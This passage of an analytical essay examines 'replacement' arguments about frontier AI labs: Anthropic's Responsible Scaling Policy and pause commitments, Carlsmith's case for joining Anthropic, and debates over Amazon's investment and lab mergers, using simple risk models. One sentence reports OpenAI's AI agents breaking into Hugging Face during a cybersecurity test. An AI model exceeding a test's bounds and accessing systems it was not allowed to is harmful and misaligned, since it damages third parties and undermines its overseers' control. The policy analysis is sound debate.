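The objection is right when a single company takes over everything a lab has. Microsoft came close to this in March 2024, when it hired most of Inflection's staff. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated the deal as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought Inflection. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* explained that Microsoft had also gained access to Inflection's intellectual property and could continue with its plans for consumer products. The CMA allowed the deal because Inflection had few users and put little pressure on its competitors.

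Suppose instead that A takes over all of S and keeps its staff, chips and customers working exactly as before. A gains S's $30 billion of revenue, its 500 researchers and its hazard rate of 0.05, so *d* is 1 for all three. An argument that began with revenue and ended with the chance of building a dangerous system would now reach the right answer, whichever of the three quantities the speaker had in mind. The exception is the number of labs near the frontier, which falls from three to two.

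After the takeover, the average wait for the first system is still four years. If A runs its new division as carelessly as the rest of the company, and only the first system matters, the risk goes back up from 26% to 30%. A defender of S's independence would have a good case, provided that A would otherwise take it over.

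## Published arguments that change meaning partway

People who argue about AI labs seldom write out their premises, and when someone else does, the slot often changes meaning from one step to the next. This happens in Anthropic's safety policy, in a philosopher's account of why he joined the company, and in two informal debates, one about Amazon's investment in Anthropic and one about mergers between labs. The debaters were writing quick comments and might have supplied the missing premises if asked.

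### If one developer paused

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Before February 2026, the policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that the risk from the whole industry is what matters. It says that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the world could be less safe. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

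| Step | What the slot means |
|---|---|
| One careful developer pauses and the others carry on. | Nothing yet |
| The developers with the weakest protections set the pace. | First place, or the speed of the field |
| The careful developer can no longer do safety research or benefit the public. | A place near the frontier |
| The world is less safe. | The total risk of catastrophe |

In a running race, the leader sets the pace. If Anthropic pauses, the next developer takes the lead, but it isn't necessarily the least careful one. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have led Epoch AI's index in August 2026 by more than four points. On this reading, the argument also needs the premise that OpenAI's protections are much weaker than Anthropic's.

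"Set the pace" could also mean "determine how dangerous things are". In Polborn's model, the least restrained developer determines the danger whether or not Anthropic pauses, so a pause by a more careful lab can't make this problem worse.

The argument also needs a premise that connects losing the lead with danger, and the obvious one is that only the first dangerous system matters. Even then, the risk depends on how long the pause lasts. Take the three labs A, B and S, each with a hazard rate of 0.10 a year. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if S is first and 30% if A or B is. If S pauses for six months and then returns to its old rate, there is a 9.5% chance that A or B finishes during the pause. S's chance of being first therefore falls from 33.3% to 30.2%, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 23.3% to 24.0%.

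That assumes S learns nothing during the pause. If six months of safety work brought S's risk below 7.9%, the pause would make the world safer. If every system matters, any reduction in S's risk would be a gain, because it makes no difference who finishes first.

Anthropic could repair the argument by stating how long a pause it has in mind, who would take the lead, and why being first matters. The argument would then be a good reason not to pause for years with a careless rival close behind, but a poor reason to rule out a pause of a few weeks.

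Anthropic has tried something like the short version. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks so that it had time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

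Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks corresponds to about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index. Losing that many points in August would have put Anthropic behind OpenAI but still well ahead of Moonshot and Google. Anthropic would have dropped a rank but stayed near the frontier, where it needs to be for its safety research.

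Other developers don't always carry on, either. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI paused because of an accident, so this doesn't show that it would pause if Anthropic did.

### The promise to wait when ahead

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic makes a more exact promise, labeled "Anthropic in the lead". It applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research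 scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research is doubling the pace of AI progress.

This promise avoids most of the vagueness of "set the pace". The slot is being first to reach a given level of capability, the successor is any competitor that can also reach it, and the date is "soon". But the promise depends on what rivals' models can do, while the argument about pausing depends on how well rivals protect against harm. Suppose a rival is three weeks behind Anthropic and just as careful. If Anthropic paused, that careful rival would set the pace, so the argument gives no reason against pausing. Yet the promise doesn't require a pause, because Anthropic isn't far enough ahead.

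Another promise covers part of this gap. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, it will match their precautions, and delay if it has to. Both promises depend on evidence about secretive competitors. Without that evidence, Anthropic has not promised to wait, so doubt about the successor favours going ahead. It does say it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

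The promise to wait may already be relevant. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research, based on the models it expected to build. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, while agreeing that their catastrophic risk was low. But if American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no other lab will follow soon. The promise therefore probably doesn't bind Anthropic yet, and it may never do so if the labs stay this close.

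### How others would react to a pause

Holden Karnofsky led development of the new policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that he thinks sufficient regulation looks unlikely. They also describe a justification for the change that is unrelated to replacement. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it.

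Some defenders of the new policy expect that a company that paused alone would look alarmist, and that its rivals would then find it easier to raise funds and recruit. They also think some companies near the frontier would see the pause as an opportunity. These predictions are plausible, but they change the slot from the pace of the race to the resources that labs compete for. Drawing a conclusion about danger from them requires the same bridge premises as an argument from revenue.

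Two critics, Williams and Freund, think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted the collective action that Anthropic says is missing. Other critics add that governments could not easily ignore a company that gave up so much money. For a pause, *d* is what rivals gain divided by what the pausing lab gives up. Defenders predict that *d* would be positive, while critics hope governments would make it negative by slowing everybody down. A six-week delay to one model is too small a test to show which side is right.

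Williams and Freund nevertheless accept most of Anthropic's reasoning. They had always doubted that it would pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old promise also had an escape clause. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version let it lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The developer expected to take Anthropic's place had changed from a bad actor to an ordinary competitor, which made the replacement argument easier to use but gave less reason to think that pausing would be dangerous.

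The current policy restricts one form of the argument. Anthropic may justify going ahead by saying that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose. It calls this marginal risk analysis. If this analysis plays a major role in a decision, the company's risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with power over the board.

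The extra scrutiny is sensible, because every lab can use this reasoning at once. Suppose four labs each pose an independent 30% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is 76%, but each lab can truthfully say that it adds only 10.3 percentage points to the risk from the other three. Those four contributions add up to about 41 points, so no lab counts the remaining risk of nearly 35 points. The word "unavoidably" is also accurate only if Anthropic's decision has no effect on what the others do, and defenders and critics of a pause disagree about whether it does.

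### The landscape without Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving a large charitable funder to help design Claude's character. He later helped write *Claude's Constitution*. Carlsmith believes AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in that outcome. He still thinks the company probably does more good than harm.

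1. Frontier companies are unusually well placed to do certain good things, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. (The slot is a place near the frontier.)
2. The present AI landscape seems worse without Anthropic than with it. (The slot is everything the company holds.)
3. So the good it does probably outweighs what it adds to the race. (The slot is its contribution to the total risk.)

The good things include sharing safety research on frontier models, setting an example for the industry and supporting suitable regulation. Carlsmith is wary of counting on Anthropic to do such things when they would cripple its business. The November 2026 delay is modest evidence for his first premise, since it hurt the business without crippling it.

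The problem starts with the thought experiment in the second premise, as Carlsmith himself points out in two footnotes. In one, he says it is important to imagine what all of Anthropic's current staff might be doing instead. In the other, he says the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic is one reason that imagining the landscape without it "might mislead".

Suppose Anthropic employs 300 of the world's 1,000 AI safety researchers. Someone who imagines today's world with the company removed would count 700. But if 250 of the 300 would otherwise be doing safety research elsewhere, there would be 950 without Anthropic, a loss of 50 rather than 300. The company's place near the frontier might still be empty, so removing the company can be accurate about that place even though it overstates the loss of researchers.

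To repair the argument, Carlsmith needs to add the premise that these people do more good together at Anthropic than they would apart. He says that safety researchers at Anthropic have more colleagues who share their interests, but that they may also start to think alike or become reluctant to criticise the company, and that some might be more useful elsewhere. He thinks his own work on Claude's character is better done at Anthropic, but this is little evidence about the other 299.

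"Without Anthropic" could also mean that the company closes now or that it never existed. Someone judging its whole record has to imagine the second case, and today's AI industry is a poor starting point for that because OpenAI and Google might look quite different.

Carlsmith's decision to take the job depends on neither comparison. He says he could work at a company that did more harm than good overall, provided his own work there did good. The slot is then one job, and the relevant questions are who else would have done it and what he would have done instead. One commenter on his post suggested he could have worked towards an international treaty on advanced AI. That is the right kind of alternative to consider, whether or not it would have been a better use of his time.

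Carlsmith also thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is that somebody else might build it anyway. He considers the objection that each lab should act as it would want every similar lab to act, which would mean stopping. He answers that some developers seem determined to go ahead whatever others do, so a policy of stopping would not include them.

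One determined developer is enough to keep the technology coming, but that doesn't settle whether Anthropic should take part. Suppose that developer has a hazard rate of 0.10 a year and a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe, and S joins it at the same speed with a 10% risk. The risk falls from 30% to 20% if only the first system matters, but rises to 37% if every system matters. Either way, the average wait for the first system falls from ten years to five. Carlsmith seems to recognise that the question is open, since he wants Anthropic to be extremely careful about the risk it adds and accepts that it may one day have to drop out of the race alone.

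### Where Amazon's money would have gone

One defense of Anthropic for accepting Amazon's money is that the money would otherwise have gone to a less careful lab. One critic of that idea pointed to Anthropic's founders, who had been responsible for much of OpenAI's success with its GPT models.

1. The founders had rare skills. (The slot is talent.)
2. So without Anthropic, no other independent company that cared less about safety would have come close to OpenAI. (The slot is a place near the frontier.)
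3. So Amazon would have had no such company to invest in. (The slot is money.)

The second step works only if nobody else could have assembled a similar team. A respondent asked why a rich company couldn't have hired people away from the leading labs. If Anthropic had never existed, its founders would still have had their skills and would probably have been working at one of those labs. A rival might have failed to recruit them, but their talent alone doesn't show that it would have.

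Investors often back companies that aren't yet close to the leader, although the third step assumes they don't. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has raised billions of dollars without a frontier model. So even if the critic is right that nobody else would have been competitive, Amazon could have invested in a company that only hoped to be competitive, or spent more on its own models.

The critic and the respondent were also imagining different changes. The respondent had in mind a world where Anthropic exists but turns Amazon down, and said so later in the exchange.

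| | Anthropic never existed | Anthropic turned Amazon down |
|---|---|---|
| Where the founders work | OpenAI or elsewhere | Anthropic |
| Independent rivals close to OpenAI | Perhaps none | Anthropic, perhaps with less money |
| Whose replacement matters | Anthropic's | Amazon's, as an investor |

In the right-hand column, Anthropic still occupies the place near the frontier, so the founders' rare skills are no reason to think that place would be empty. Neither side raised the important question there, which is who would have funded Anthropic instead.

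Suppose Amazon invests $4 billion in Anthropic, while other investors put $1 billion into rival labs and $2 billion into property. If Anthropic had refused Amazon's money, it would have raised $3 billion from those other investors, and Amazon would have put $1 billion into rival labs and $3 billion into warehouses. The field has $5 billion with the deal and would have had $4 billion without it, so the deal brought $1 billion of new money into AI. Someone who followed only Amazon's money would conclude that it brought in $3 billion. The rival labs have $1 billion in either case.

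A third participant named xAI and Inflection as other companies Amazon could have backed, though perhaps they were options only because Anthropic had heated up the race. The respondent gave the familiar answer that ChatGPT would have set them going anyway. The reply was that they might not have grown so quickly. The dispute had moved from whether other labs would exist to how fast they would grow. Both sides could be right, since without Anthropic xAI might still have started in 2023 but raised its money a year later.

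Each side can repair its case by keeping to one hypothetical change. A critic who supposes that Anthropic never existed needs evidence that other companies tried and failed to hire comparable people. A respondent who supposes that Anthropic turned Amazon down needs evidence about Amazon's other options in 2023. To draw any conclusion about catastrophe, either side would also have to explain how the money affected the race.

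### Two racers or three

Another debate began with the question of whether human extinction would be less likely if OpenAI took over Anthropic against its will. The person who raised it thought not. One participant disagreed, arguing that labs have more reason to invest in safety when there are fewer of them.

| Step | What the slot means |
|---|---|
| Without Anthropic, there are two leading labs instead of three. | A place near the frontier |
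| Each is at least 1.5 times as likely to win. | A chance of being first |
| So each gets more of the benefit of its own safety work. | The value of winning safely |
| So each invests more in safety. | Money and researchers |

The figure of 1.5 is right if the three labs are equal and Anthropic closes, because OpenAI's and Google's chances each rise from one-third to one-half. But if OpenAI takes over Anthropic and keeps all its researchers and chips working, OpenAI's chance rises to two-thirds and Google's stays at one-third. That doubles OpenAI's incentive to be careful but gives Google no new reason to be.

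The figure also depends on how many labs are in the race. Ten developers were within a year of the best model in August 2026. If ten equal labs became nine, each remaining lab would be only 1.11 times as likely to win as before. The ten were far from equal, but counting only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic makes the effect look larger.

The most important missing premise is that safety work benefits a lab only if the lab wins. Armstrong and colleagues' model has this feature and supports the argument. If no team knows how able anyone is, and *μ* and *e* are both 1, going from three teams to two reduces the risk from 67% to 50%. In Polborn's model, a reckless lab can destroy itself without winning, and going from three competitors to two makes the competitors less careful.

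Shared research weakens the incentive too. Suppose half of a lab's safety work also helps whichever rival wins, as in Grace's example, and the lab cares only about avoiding a catastrophe. It can then expect two-thirds of the full benefit of its work in a race of three (one-third from winning, plus half of the remaining two-thirds) and three-quarters in a race of two. Its incentive is therefore an eighth higher in the race of two, whereas without sharing it would be half again as high.

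The person who had raised the question trusted OpenAI's leaders less than Anthropic's, which could matter a great deal. In the race between A, B and S, if only the first system matters, a careless A taking over S would raise the risk from 23.3% to 30%. The stronger incentives would have to cut the risk at the remaining labs by more than a fifth to offset this. The same person thought extinction would be less likely if Google's parent company, Alphabet, took over both OpenAI and Anthropic, because Alphabet had better security and less commercial need to hurry. On this view, it matters which lab takes over as well as how many labs remain.

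The debate then turned to how the race might end. The first participant argued that if every leading lab has to stop, having one fewer to deal with helps. The reply was that a merger creates a bigger company, which may be harder to stop than two companies half its size. "One fewer lab" refers to the number of places, but how hard a lab is to stop may depend more on its money, staff and political connections.

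The original questioner agreed that further takeovers would be more likely in a world where OpenAI had forcibly taken over Anthropic. But the question was about a freak event, not a world where such takeovers had become normal. Reasoning from the takeover back to the kind of world that would produce it is what Lewis called back-tracking, and it makes the merger look better by adding other mergers to the scenario.

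The argument can be repaired for the case where a lab closes, if the remaining labs benefit from safety mainly when they win and are not much more careless than the lab that closes. If the lab is taken over instead, the argument works only if the buyer responds strongly to its better chance of winning, because the other labs' chances stay the same.

### Comparing whole worlds

All these arguments go wrong by moving from a part of the situation to the whole, so one might drop slots altogether and ask whether the world is safer with the lab or without it. Amodei makes a claim of this sort in his November 2026 essay, where he says Anthropic was founded on the idea that it could reduce the overall risk from AI below what it would be if the company didn't exist. That claim could be true even if nobody would have taken Anthropic's place.

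As Amodei describes it, a race to the top works through example and competition. He says explicitly that it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

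But the argument now relies on slots again. A company that loses candidates has a reason to change only if it wanted to hire them, so this mechanism works only if Anthropic hires people its rivals would otherwise have hired. If it hired only people who would never have worked at another lab, the other labs would have no losses to learn from. The race to the top therefore requires a *d* above 0 for recruits, although it doesn't require another lab to take Anthropic's place.

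Describing a whole world requires answering the same questions about staff, money and speed. The table does this for S, the careful lab that joined A, B and C. With S, the average wait for the first dangerous system is four years, and the risk is 26% if only that first system matters. Each row uses a different guess about what S's researchers would do if S had never existed.

| What S's researchers do without S | Average wait | Risk | S's effect on the risk |
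|---|---|---|---|
| Leave AI, with no effect on A, B and C | 5 years | 30% | −4 points |
| Join A, B and C, which become 10% faster and cut their risk to 27% | 4.5 years | 27% | −1 point |
| Start a lab just like S | 4 years | 26% | 0 |
| Advise governments, whose rules cut the risk at A, B and C to 25% | 5 years | 25% | +1 point |

Each row describes a whole world. S does good in two of them, does harm in one and makes no difference in the other. Someone who says only that the world seems safer with S could have either of the first two rows in mind, or a mixture. Two people could agree that S does good without noticing that one imagines its researchers would otherwise leave AI and the other imagines they would speed up its rivals.

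Comparing whole worlds removes the ambiguity only if someone fills in the table. The comparison then has an advantage over arguing about slots, because the total risk includes all the effects and nobody has to make an unstated guess about how a change in revenue becomes a change in danger. If the table is left empty, the comparison hides the ambiguity better than the word "slot" does, since a general impression has no premises for a critic to question.

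Comparing a world with the lab to a world without it can also leave out better options. Amodei admits a tension in his strategy, since a leading company can pull the others upwards with more force but also speeds up the field. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as an argument against Anthropic's approach. He thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which encourages its rivals to do both, when it could set an example from second place. He also thinks the safety standard at Anthropic's "top" is far too low.

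His alternative is a slower Anthropic, so comparing Anthropic with no Anthropic doesn't address his argument. Suppose the risk is 30% without S, 26% with S competing for the lead, and 24% with S deliberately staying a few months behind. Someone who compares only the first two cases will credit S with reducing the risk by 4 points and miss the 2 points it adds by trying to lead.
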